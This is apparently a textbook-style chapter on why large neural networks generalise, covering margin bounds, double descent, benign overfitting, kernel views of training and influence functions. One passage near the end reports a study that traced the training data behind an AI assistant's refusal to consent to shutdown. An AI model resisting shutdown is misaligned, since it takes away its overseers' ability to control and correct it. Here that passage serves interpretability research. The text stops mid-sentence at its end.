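By the mid-1990s, researchers knew that networks often generalised well from fewer training cases than they had weights, which the VC bounds could not explain. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, proved a bound for classification that depends on the size of the weights and not on their number. Take a network with one hidden layer of S-shaped units and d inputs of limited size, and let S be the largest total of absolute weights entering any unit. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the probability of misclassifying a new case is at most

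(proportion of training cases without a clear margin) + S³ √(log d / N).

With labels of 1 and −1, a training case has a clear margin if the output has the correct sign and is far enough from zero. A low mean squared error guarantees that most cases meet this condition. If it is 0.04, for example, at most 16% of outputs can have the wrong sign or lie within 0.5 of zero.

The number of hidden units does not appear because, by Barron's averaging argument, k suitably scaled units can approximate the whole network with a mean squared error of about S²/k. A network with a million small output weights is therefore close to one with far fewer units, and at that precision it can produce few labellings beyond those of the smaller network.

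The VC dimension ignores this, because it counts a labelling even if the outputs are only just on the correct side of zero. Bartlett points out that a network with unlimited hidden units and bounded weights can satisfy his bound even if its VC dimension is infinite. The lower limits from VC theory still hold for methods that use only the proportion of training cases classified correctly, but Bartlett's bound also uses the margins.

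This result weakened the case for counting parameters well before modern networks arrived. It gave a theoretical reason to use weight decay and early stopping, and it showed that having more weights than training cases need not prevent generalisation. But it is poor as a numerical guarantee. With 256 inputs, 10,000 cases and all constants dropped, the second term is about 0.19 for S = 2 but 1.5 for S = 4, which is useless as a bound because a probability cannot exceed 1. Offsetting a doubling of S takes 64 times as much data. The exponent of S also increases with depth, from 3 for two layers of weights to 55 for ten.

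### Curvature in large networks

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) revives the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + α) under the name effective dimensionality, and describes it as the number of parameters that the data determine. It treats the sum as a quantity that can form part of a bound on test error, not as a bound itself. The same sum appears in some explanations of double descent.

The sum is hard to calculate for a large network. A network with 410,880 weights has a Hessian with about 169 billion entries, so researchers usually calculate only the largest eigenvalues. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) compares a nonlinear network of this size with a linear one in which all but 900 directions are flat. On whitened data, where the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the 900 most sharply curved directions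 of the nonlinear network had almost no overlap with the flat directions of the linear one. This suggests that the loss curves sharply in only about 0.2% of the dimensions. The separation was less clear on the original data, because differences in variance between inputs also affected the curvature.

*A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) found that the shortcut of counting nonzero eigenvalues works only for some activation functions. The count was a valid measure for networks with enough polynomial units. For units based on the error function, an S-shaped curve, every eigenvalue was nonzero however large the network was. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) likewise found that eigenvalues in small networks decline gradually towards zero, with no obvious place to stop counting.

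The effective number of parameters avoids an abrupt cutoff but depends heavily on α. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) applies the sum to language models and analyses eigenvalues that decline as a power law. If the kth eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k², reducing α by a factor of 100 increases the effective number about tenfold. Very small eigenvalues also add up, so a billion directions with eigenvalues a million times smaller than α would together count as 1,000 parameters.

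The eigenvalues reflect the architecture as well as the data. In *Depth, Not Data* (2026), the ratio of large to small eigenvalues grew in proportion to depth in networks of two to seven layers, even though whitening had removed differences in variance between the inputs. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) showed that for linear classification networks trained with squared error, the sharpness of the solution is directly related to the share of cases in the largest class. A higher eigenvalue may therefore reflect a deeper network or less balanced classes rather than a more detailed learned pattern.

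Two networks that compute the same function can have different counts. Suppose a rectified linear unit with input weight u and output weight v exactly fits a single case with x = 1 and y = 1. The only nonzero eigenvalue is u² + v². It is 2 when u = v = 1 and 100.01 when u = 10 and v = 0.1, although the output is the same for every input. If α = 1, the first setting counts as 0.67 of a parameter and the second as 0.99. Training with weight decay would favour the first, but training without it could reach either.

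The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, where no eigenvalue is negative. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the distribution of eigenvalues for OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, using short passages from a public text collection, and found that some were negative and very large in magnitude. The estimate is only indicative, because it used ten steps of an approximate method and OpenAI's training data are unknown. But if the result is right, the sum has no clear meaning for that model on those passages. With α = 1, a curvature of −0.5 would count as −1 parameter, and a curvature of −2 would count as 2.

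## Why networks that fit their training data exactly can still predict well

Large neural networks often reach zero training error, which the literature calls interpolation, and still predict well on new cases. This contradicts a common rule in statistics textbooks that a model with zero training error has fitted the noise in its data and will predict poorly. Weight decay and early stopping can keep a network's effective number of parameters far below its number of weights, but many of these networks predict well without either.

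### Early experiments with oversized networks

Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, trained networks to recognise ten people from photographs, using five training images and five test images of each person. The smallest network had six hidden units and 7,810 weights, or 156 per training image. The largest had 14 hidden units and 18,210 weights, or 364 per training image. The largest network had the lowest training error and the lowest test error. Training all the networks for twice as long made little difference.

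This experiment does not show how a network with fewer weights than images would have performed. Even a network with one hidden unit would have had about 1,300 weights for 50 images.

Lawrence and colleagues thought the larger networks did better because they were easier to train. To test this, they generated data from a network with ten hidden units, so that another network of that size could in principle fit the data perfectly. None of the networks did so within 500,000 updates. With 2,000 training cases, networks with 40 hidden units had the lowest average error on both the training and test data. The researchers expected this advantage to disappear if training could find the best weights for the small networks.

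*Overfitting in Neural Nets* (Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, 2000) compared networks with polynomials by fitting both to 21 points from the curve sin(x/3), with noise of up to 0.25 added in either direction. A polynomial of order 10 fitted the curve well. One of order 20 fitted the noisy points closely but was badly wrong between them. A network with 50 hidden units and 151 weights stayed close to the curve, even after 100,000 updates.

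Caruana and colleagues also found that the training algorithm affected how well a network predicted. On a second curve, which was gentle on the left and wavier on the right, they compared ordinary gradient descent with conjugate gradient, a faster minimisation method. Conjugate gradient reached a lower training error but predicted worse, because it fitted noise in the gentle part of the curve. They argued that gradient descent from small weights takes many updates to produce large ones, so it reaches smooth functions first. When they trained a network with 800 hidden units to pronounce English text, its outputs came to resemble those of the best network with 10 hidden units, then 25, then 50.

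In tests on seven problems, using networks with up to 800 hidden units, oversized networks did worse than smaller ones on only three problems, and the difference was small. However, these tests used early stopping, so they are not evidence about networks that fit their training data exactly.

### Networks can fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested several standard explanations at once. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and made a second version in which every label was random. The second version has no pattern to learn, so a classifier trained on it should label about 10% of new images correctly. They trained the same networks on both versions with the same settings.

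| Network | Weights | Test accuracy after true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

These results are for training without weight decay or random cropping of the images. All three networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. They have similar numbers of weights, but their test accuracies range from 52% to 86%. The difference must come from which of the many exact fits each network learns, and the convolutional networks have a better inductive bias for photographs.

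Zhang and colleagues also replaced the images with random pixels, and the networks still fitted the labels. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reproduced 95.20% of the random labels in its training set.

The experiment changes only the labels. The architecture, the training algorithm, the settings and the number of cases stay the same, yet the difference between training and test error rises from about 14 percentage points to about 90. Any explanation that depends only on the things that stayed the same predicts the same difference in both cases, so it cannot explain the good result. This excludes several explanations:

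- **VC dimension.** If a network can reproduce arbitrary labels on its whole training set, the VC bounds allow it any test error at all.
- **Rademacher complexity.** This measures how well the best function in a family matches random labels of 1 and −1, averaged over many random labellings. A value near 0 would guarantee that training error is close to test error. The experiment suggests that the value for these networks is near 1, its maximum, so the guarantee is empty.
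- **Uniform stability.** This is the most that replacing one training case can change the loss on any case. It is a property of the algorithm alone, so it is the same for true labels as for random ones.
- **A small set of reachable functions.** Gradient descent might in practice reach only the simpler functions that a network can represent. But it did reach functions that fit random labels.

The last point does not rule out that gradient descent tends to find simple functions when they fit the data, and complicated ones only when no simpler function fits. The experiment also does not rule out bounds that depend on the fitted weights or margins, because these may differ between true and random labels. Bartlett's bound is of this kind, but Zhang and colleagues noted that it does not apply to networks of rectified linear units, and that later versions did not seem to explain their results.

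Explicit regularisation matters less than the older theory suggests. Adding weight decay and random cropping raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where removing all explicit regularisation reduced accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%. Random guessing would give 0.1%, so most of the network's accuracy still needs another explanation.

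### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, studied what happens as a model grows past the size at which it can first fit its data exactly. In their main experiment, they used 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. Each hidden unit was a wave with a random, fixed frequency, and training adjusted only the output weights. When several sets of output weights fitted the data equally well, the researchers chose the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, known as the minimum-norm solution.

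As the number of hidden units grew, test error followed a pattern called double descent. It first fell and then rose, as the bias-variance tradeoff predicts. It peaked at 10,000 hidden units, one for each training image, where the model had just enough units to fit its data exactly and was useless for classifying new digits. With more units, test error fell again, eventually below its lowest value before the peak.

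At the peak, there is typically only one exact fit, and it may be very irregular. With more hidden units, there are many exact fits, and the one with the smallest norm can be much smoother. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this by fitting ten data points with a network of rectified linear units whose input weights were random. The minimum-norm solution had a norm of about 695 with 40 units and 159 with 4,000 units, and the curve fitted with 4,000 units looked smoother.

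They found a similar pattern when they trained all the weights of a network with one hidden layer. With 4,000 images and ten outputs, the network had 40,000 target values to fit, and test error peaked at about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden units. The pattern is harder to see in such networks because small ones are sensitive to their starting weights. Belkin and colleagues suggested that statisticians had overlooked the second descent because they usually worked with a few fixed variables, or used regularisation, which flattens the peak. But *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) lists related work from 1989 onwards.

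Double descent also casts doubt on Caruana and colleagues' comparison of polynomials with networks. Their polynomial of order 20 had 21 coefficients, as many as they had data points, and this is the size at which double descent predicts the highest test error. Their network had seven times as many weights as data points.

### How variance changes with width

Test error alone cannot show whether variance falls as a network grows. As *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* points out, test error also falls if variance rises but bias falls by more.

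Neal and colleagues measured bias and variance separately. They drew 50 bootstrap samples from one training set, trained a one-hidden-layer network on each sample, and repeated this for many widths. Both squared bias and variance fell as width increased, even when the original training set had only 100 images. They used no weight decay, and they kept training most of the networks long after the networks fitted their data exactly.

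To estimate the two sources of variance separately, they trained 100 networks of each width, pairing each of ten training sets with each of ten random starts. As the networks became wider, the variance due to the starting weights fell a lot, while the variance due to the training set rose slowly and then levelled off.

In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) used larger convolutional networks. They divided the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into two random halves and trained a network on each. Half the squared distance between the two networks' outputs is an unbiased estimate of the variance. For example, if one network gives a class a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.8, that class contributes ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. The researchers averaged this estimate over the test images and three random divisions of the data,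 then subtracted the variance from the total squared error to get the squared bias. As in 1992, the squared bias includes any noise in the labels.

Squared bias fell steadily with width, while variance rose and then fell. The shape of the test error curve depends on which is larger. With the original labels, squared bias was much larger, so test error fell steadily. When Yang and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones, the peak in variance became high enough to produce double descent. They noted that variance also rises before falling in the graphs of Neal and colleagues. The dip that Geman and colleagues saw in their largest networks may have been part of the same pattern.

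Yang and colleagues also proved that this happens in a simple linear network. It has d inputs and p = γd hidden units, whose input weights are random and fixed. The data are unlimited and have no noise. If γ is less than 1, the network can represent only the part of the true function that lies in p random directions. On average it recovers a fraction γ of the function. If the true function has size 1, then, with almost no weight decay,

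squared bias = (1 − γ)²,

variance = γ(1 − γ).

The variance peaks at 0.25 when γ = ½, and both terms reach zero at γ = 1. Since the data are unlimited, all of this variance comes from the random hidden units. The example shows that width can reduce variance by making the result depend less on the random start. It does not explain why variance due to the training sample should stay low when the data are limited and noisy.

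### Minimum-norm regression

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, showed that linear regression also produces double descent. Suppose that

y = w·x + noise,

where x contains p independent inputs with mean zero and variance 1. There are N training cases, and γ is now p/N, the number of parameters per case. The squared length of w, or signal strength, is 5, and the noise has variance 1.

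When γ is less than 1, one set of weights fits the training data best, but when γ is more than 1, infinitely many sets fit it exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero converges to the exact solution with the smallest norm, even without an explicit penalty on the norm. Each update adds multiples of training inputs to the weights, so the weights are always a linear combination of those inputs. Only one such combination fits the data exactly, and it has the smallest norm of all the exact solutions.

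Below γ = 1, the fit has no bias, and in large samples its variance is

γ/(1 − γ).

Above γ = 1, the N training cases contain information about only N of the p directions. On average, a fraction 1/γ of the squared length of w lies in those directions, and the minimum-norm solution sets the rest to zero. In large samples this gives

squared bias = 5(1 − 1/γ),

variance = 1/(γ − 1).

| γ (parameters per case) | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
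|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

The sum does not include the noise in the new case, which would add 1 to every row.

The peak occurs because, when p is close to N, the training inputs barely vary in some directions. If they vary by only 0.1 along a direction, an error of 1 in a label can change the weight for that direction by 10. The prediction for a new case with a typical value of 1 in that direction is then off by about 10. With many more inputs than cases, every training case differs substantially from the others, so small weights are enough to fit the noise.

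The table treats the training inputs as fixed and averages only over the noise. If the inputs also vary between training sets, as they do in the network experiments, the average fitted weights are w/γ. At γ = 2, the squared bias is then 5 × (1 − ½)² = 1.25 and the variance is 2.25, so the total is still 3.5. Yang and colleagues point out this difference because it affects any comparison between their measurements and the theory.

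The largest models have no advantage in this example. After the peak, the error falls to about 3.5 at γ = 1.8 and then rises towards 5, the error from always predicting zero. A model with γ = 0.5 does much better. Larger models don't help here because the true function changes with the model. Every input is relevant and the total signal is always 5, so adding inputs spreads the same signal over more unknown weights. This differs from enlarging a network in practice, where the task stays the same and the larger network can represent more of it.

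We can include this benefit by supposing that the true function depends on a very large number of inputs and the model uses only some of them. The omitted inputs then behave like extra noise. Let s be the share of the signal that the model omits, and suppose that s = 1/(1 + γ)². Above γ = 1, the error is

5s + 5(1 − s)(1 − 1/γ) + (1 + 5s)/(γ − 1).

The lowest error is about 4.6 below the peak, at γ = 0.2, and about 4.1 above it, at γ = 3. An exact fit now gives the best result, although the advantage is small and disappears by γ = 10.

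### When fitting noise does little harm

A model that fits noisy labels exactly can predict well only if the fitted noise has little effect on new cases and the model keeps the signal. At γ = 10 in the table, the variance is only 0.11, but the model has lost most of the signal. A model can meet both conditions if a few inputs vary a lot and carry the signal, while a very large number of other inputs each vary slightly.

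Suppose there are 1,000 training cases. Ten strong inputs, each with variance 1, determine y apart from noise, which also has variance 1. Another 100,000 weak inputs, each with variance 0.0001, are unrelated to y. A minimum-norm solution relies mainly on the strong inputs, because small weights on them can change the output a lot. It uses the weak inputs to fit what remains, which is mostly noise.

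Each training case has its own pattern of weak inputs, and these patterns barely overlap. The dot product of a case's weak inputs with themselves is about 10, but with another case's weak inputs it is typically about 0.03. Correcting the output for one training case by 1 therefore changes the output for a new case by only about 0.003. The 1,000 corrections have random signs, so together they change a new prediction by about 0.1, which adds about 0.01 to the variance.

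Estimating the ten strong weights contributes another 10/1,000 = 0.01. The weak inputs also act like weight decay with α = 10, which shrinks the strong weights by about 1%. The model fits every noisy label exactly, but its expected error on new cases is only about 0.02 above the minimum, plus a very small bias. With 2,000 weak inputs instead of 100,000, they would add about 1 to the variance, as much as the noise.

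Peter Bartlett and colleagues named this phenomenon benign overfitting in 2020. A later review by Bartlett and others describes the fitted function as a simple part that predicts plus a "spiky" part that fits the noise (as reported in Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, 2026).

The example depends on the strong inputs carrying the signal. If the weak inputs carried it, the minimum-norm solution would lose almost all of it. Fitting noise can also harm real networks' predictions. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted all the labels and test error rose steadily towards 90%.

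### The dispute over classical theory

These results do not contradict any theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that large networks do not meet the conditions of VC theory, so the theory does not guarantee that their error on new cases will be close to their training error, but this does not imply that they will predict badly. No such guarantee is possible for an exact fit to noisy labels. If even the best classifier is wrong on 10% of new cases, a classifier with zero training error must have a gap of at least 10 percentage points between the two errors, however much data there is.

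Some researchers argue that the apparent failure comes from counting parameters badly. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Curth and others re-examined several methods other than deep learning in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023). When Curth's group measured model size by the effective number of parameters, the second descent disappeared and the error curve had the usual U-shape.

Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, show why the choice of scale matters. Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to each tree until the trees could fit the data exactly, then added more trees, and plotted both changes along a single axis. But averaging more trees mainly reduces variance, so it is odd to treat it as making the model more flexible.

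The same objection applies to minimum-norm regression. One could measure the size of a fit by how much noise it passes on to new predictions, calculated as the variance in the table multiplied by N. This gives 10N at γ = 1.1, N at γ = 2 and only 0.11N at γ = 10, so the models with the most weights count as small. The measure is a useful correction to counting weights, but it almost restates the fact that variance falls, without explaining why. It also has not settled the matter for deep networks.

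In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that any very flexible model can fit its training data exactly and still predict well if it prefers simpler functions among those that fit. Wilson and Pavel Izmailov had earlier reproduced the random-label results with Gaussian processes, which are not neural networks. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that a minimum-norm kernel method with no regularisation fitted the MNIST training labels exactly but misclassified only 1.2% of new digits.

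Belkin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues place more emphasis on the training algorithm. A theorem about every function with low training error cannot explain why one exact fit is better than another, so a complete theory must identify which fit the algorithm selects. For linear models, it selects the minimum-norm solution. For deep networks, the evidence on how much the algorithm matters is mixed. Caruana and colleagues found that conjugate gradient and gradient descent gave very different results with the same network, but Neal and colleagues found that variance fell as width increased under several algorithms.

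A small norm also does not fully explain good predictions. When Zhang and colleagues transformed the MNIST images before fitting their kernel method, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, yet the test error halved. The norm is useful for comparing exact fits that use the same inputs, but can be misleading when the inputs differ.

Sterkenburg and colleagues criticise explanations based on simplicity more broadly. In VC theory, a small family of functions provably generalises in a certain sense, whatever those functions are. The newer explanations instead rely on the idea that individual functions are better if they are simple, and no comparable theorem supports this. Whether a function counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe it. Bounds exist for individual functions with short descriptions, but they are useful only if such a function fits the data, which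 depends on the task.

Much of the dispute is therefore about different parts of one explanation. A bound can show that a network with a short description will generalise. We also need a theory of optimisation to explain why training finds such a network, and facts about the data to explain why one exists. Wilson is right that none of this requires abandoning statistical theory, but the older theory alone would not have predicted which large networks would succeed.

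### Language models and a single pass through the data

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers often train large models on so much text that most of it appears only once or a few times. During a first pass, each batch is new to the model, so the model's loss on the batch before the update estimates its test loss at that moment, provided the batches are random samples from the same source and do not repeat earlier text.

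Such a model has nearly the same error on training and test data, so that difference needs less explanation than why its loss falls as quickly as it does. Exact fit still matters when passages occur many times in the data, or when developers later train a model repeatedly on a small set of examples.

Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly could take a billion weights, since it has about a million images and a thousand outputs. They thought the ordinary U-shaped curve might apply to many ImageNet classifiers because those networks were smaller than that. The estimate is rough, because the network that reproduced 95% of the random ImageNet labels had far fewer than a billion weights.

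The amount of data also changes what a bound can show. Suppose that we can describe a trained network in K bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data. If the loss on each case is between 0 and 1 and the N cases are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ the test loss exceeds the training loss by no more than

√[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2N)].

The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, with a smaller probability of failure allowed for functions with longer descriptions. At four bits per weight, the small Inception network takes 6.6 million bits to describe. With 50,000 images, the bound is about 6.8, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. A language model with a billion weights takes four billion bits, but if it trains on 20 billion tokens, the bound is about 0.26.

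That calculation is not valid as it stands, because neighbouring tokens are not independent and the usual loss has no upper limit. Finzi and colleagues (2025) dealt with both problems in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. They compared the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text, which does not require independent tokens. Their bound depends on the number of weights per token, how much the loss varies, and how much accuracy the model loses when its weights are stored in a few bits each. If developers increase the weights and the data in proportion, the number of weights per token stays the same while the other two quantities shrink, so the bound becomes tighter as models grow.

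This guarantee covers new continuations of the contexts in the training data, but not new kinds of documents or questions unlike anything in the training text. It limits only the difference between training and test loss, so it does not explain why the training loss is low.

### Good predictions and internal computation

None of these results shows how a trained network computes its outputs. In minimum-norm regression, for example, the fitted weights are a combination of the training inputs, w = Σₙ αₙxₙ, so there are two ways to calculate a prediction:

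w·x = Σₙ αₙ(xₙ·x).

The left-hand side multiplies each input by a stored weight. The right-hand side compares the new case with every training case and adds up the results. The two procedures always give the same answer, so they have the same bias, variance and test error.

A network that predicts poorly can also have useful hidden layers. Training on random labels teaches a network nothing that helps it predict labels for new images. Yet *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that such training sometimes helps a network later learn a real task with different images, because it has already learned some of the structure of the images. In other cases the training does harm, because the later layers have become too specialised.

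## Tracing predictions back to the training data

An estimator is a function of its training data, so we can ask which training examples are responsible for a particular prediction. This is easy to answer for a nearest-neighbour rule but harder for a network, because the training data affect a network's output only through its weights.

### Predictions as weighted sums

A linear smoother is an estimator whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training outputs:

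f(x) = Σₙ sₙ(x) yₙ.

The smoother weights sₙ(x) depend on the inputs but not on the outputs. In the k-nearest-neighbour rule, sₙ(x) is 1/k for the k nearest cases and zero for all the others. In kernel regression,

sₙ(x) = K(x, xₙ)/Σₘ K(x, xₘ),

where the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are.

Suppose a lender has records of three past applicants, at distances 0, 1 and 2 from a new one. The table shows their smoother weights for two nearest neighbours and for kernel regression with K = e^(−distance²/2).

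| Distance | Repaid (y) | Two nearest neighbours | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Prediction | | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Linear regression is also a smoother, but its weights can be negative. If we fit a line to cases at x = 0, 1 and 2, the prediction at x = 2 is a sum of their outputs with weights −1/6, 1/3 and 5/6. Raising the output at x = 0 tilts the line and so lowers the prediction at x = 2. The weight 5/6 is hₙ from the discussion of effective parameters, because it measures how much a case's output affects its own fitted value.

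### When a network behaves like a smoother

If training changes a network's weights only slightly from their starting values w₀, then

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀).

The network is then approximately linear in its weights. One step of gradient descent on half the summed squared error changes the output at x by about

η Σₙ (yₙ − f(xₙ)) K(x, xₙ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

This K is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the weight changes that raise the output at x′ also raise it at x.

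The kernel usually changes during training. For a rectified linear unit with input weight u and output weight v, the kernel at positive inputs is (u² + v²)xx′. Suppose u and v both start at 1 and the only training case is x = 1, y = 4. Gradient descent with very small steps ends at u = v = 2, so the kernel grows from 2xx′ to 8xx′.

In a very wide network, each weight needs to move only a little during training. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) notes that this result assumes gradient descent runs for a limited time, and that the training dynamics reduce to those of a linear model when the loss is squared error.

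With a fixed kernel, gradient descent from zero converges to a kernel solution, as *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) shows. Without weight decay, its smoother weights are

s(x) = Q⁻¹k(x),

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input, and Q is the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs. Unlike the kernel regression in the table, this solution fits the training outputs exactly. For such a network we can say precisely how much each training output contributes to a prediction. Practical networks have finite width, usually train with cross-entropy, and can learn features that no fixed kernel matches.

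### Domingos's claim about kernel machines

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, made a similar claim for networks of any width. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of kernel values, Σₙ aₙK(x, xₙ), of which minimum-norm regression is an example. If gradient descent takes infinitesimal steps, the output at x changes at the rate

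df(x)/dt = −Σₙ L′ₙ(t) K_t(x, xₙ),

where L′ₙ is the derivative of the loss on case n with respect to the network's output for that case, and K_t is the tangent kernel at time t. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σₙ aₙ(x) K_path(x, xₙ).

Here f₀ is the network before training, K_path is the integral of K_t over training, and aₙ(x) is a weighted average of −L′ₙ. Domingos concluded that a network's weights are effectively a superposition of its training examples, and argued that this casts doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new representations of the data.

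The equation is correct for small enough steps, and it divides the change in an output among the training examples. But the coefficients aₙ depend on the new input x, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark, while those of an ordinary kernel machine are the same for every input. If the coefficients can vary freely with x, we can write almost any function in this form, so the form by itself tells us little about the network.

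The path kernel also depends on the training outputs, because they help determine the path the weights take. Changing one output would change the kernel as well as that example's term in the sum, so the network is not a linear smoother. The tangent kernel can change as the weights change, so the theorem does not rule out that the network learns representations.

*Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains that kernel machines are appealing for interpretability because, when the kernel measures distance, the training cases closest to an input are responsible for the output. With a path kernel, two inputs are close if the network's gradients at them were similar during training. Domingos points out that the peaks of a sine wave are all close in this sense, however far apart they are. A person might see no resemblance between two such inputs.

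### The influence function

The influence function estimates what would happen if one example had more or less weight in training. Give case m an extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/N) Σₙ L(yₙ, f(xₙ; w)) + ε L(y_m, f(x_m; w)).

The gradient of this expression is zero at the minimum for every value of ε. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

A (dw/dε) + ∇L_m = 0, so dw/dε = −A⁻¹∇L_m.

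A is the curvature matrix from White's limit law, calculated here from the training set, and ∇L_m is the gradient of the loss on case m. Removing the case corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted change in the weights is

(1/N) A⁻¹∇L_m.

For example, the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4. The mean is the value of w that minimises the average of ½(y − w)², which has a curvature of 1. At w = 4, the gradient for y = 10 is −(10 − 4) = −6, so the formula predicts that dropping the 10 will change the mean by −6/4 = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

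The formula is inaccurate here because it keeps the curvature fixed, although removing one of the four cases lowers the total curvature by a quarter. In linear regression, dividing the prediction by 1 − h_m corrects this exactly. When we fit a mean to four cases, each has h_m = ¼, so the corrected prediction is −1.5/(1 − ¼) = −2. With thousands of cases and few parameters, the correction is usually negligible.

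Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to study how sensitive an estimator is to unusual observations. As *The Statistical Compass* (2026) shows, the influence function of the mean is x − μ, which is unbounded, so one extreme value can move the mean any distance. The influence function of the median is bounded. Dropping the 10 in the example moves the median from 2.5 to 2, as it would if the 10 were 1,000.

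To find the influence on a prediction or a test loss, let q(w) be that quantity. Removing case m changes it by about

(1/N) ∇qᵀA⁻¹∇L_m.

If q is the loss on a test case, a positive result means that removing the training example would increase that loss. *Concept Influence* (2026) allows q to be any differentiable measure of behaviour.

The formula fails for networks that fit their training data exactly under squared error. Every training error is then zero, so every ∇L_m is zero, and the numerator is zero as if no example mattered. But removing an example can still change the fit a great deal, as in minimum-norm regression. If the network has more weights than training outputs, A also has no inverse.

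### From regression to language models

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017. Inverting A takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of weights, too many for a large network. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) reports that Koh and Liang instead used iterative methods that approximate A⁻¹∇q without forming the matrix. They also added a constant λ to every eigenvalue, a step called damping, so that an inverse would exist. An analyst needs to solve for A⁻¹∇q only once per query and can then multiply it by the gradient of each training example, which takes far less computation than retraining the network without each example in turn.

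*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its curvature matrix from two much smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two smaller matrices have about two million entries in total, compared with a trillion in the full matrix.

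One of their queries was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training sequences shared short strings of words with the dialogue but had little or no connection in meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, talks with a crew who are about to leave it. Another described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues also reported the following patterns:

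- Influence was spread over many sequences, so typical outputs did not seem to come from memorising a handful of them.
- Larger models showed more abstract connections, including connections between languages.
- Influence fell almost to zero when the order of key phrases was reversed. A training sequence mattered only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer.
- The main influences on role-playing were examples or descriptions of similar behaviour, which suggested imitation and not sophisticated planning.

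The assistant in the dialogue had been trained further, but the calculations covered only the model's original training. They also covered only some of its layers and a fraction of its training text, so they may have missed more influential sequences. The imitation result therefore supports one explanation of the dialogue but does not rule out others.

### What the formula estimates in a network

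Samyadeep Basu and colleagues reported in 2020 that influence estimates for deep networks often failed to match the effect of retraining without an example, and called them "fragile". The accuracy depended on the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay and the test case. Bae and colleagues replied that the formula estimates a different quantity. They divided the mismatch into five parts:

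- **Warm-start gap.** The formula describes a small move away from the trained weights, whereas retraining starts again and may reach a different minimum.
- **Proximity gap.** Damping keeps the estimate close to the trained weights.
- **Non-convergence gap.** Training often stops before a minimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer.
- **Linearisation error.** The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
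- **Solver error.** Iterative methods only approximate A⁻¹∇q.

The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the mismatch in the networks they tested. They therefore defined a new target, the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained weights w_s, even if training has not converged. For squared error, it finds the weights that minimise

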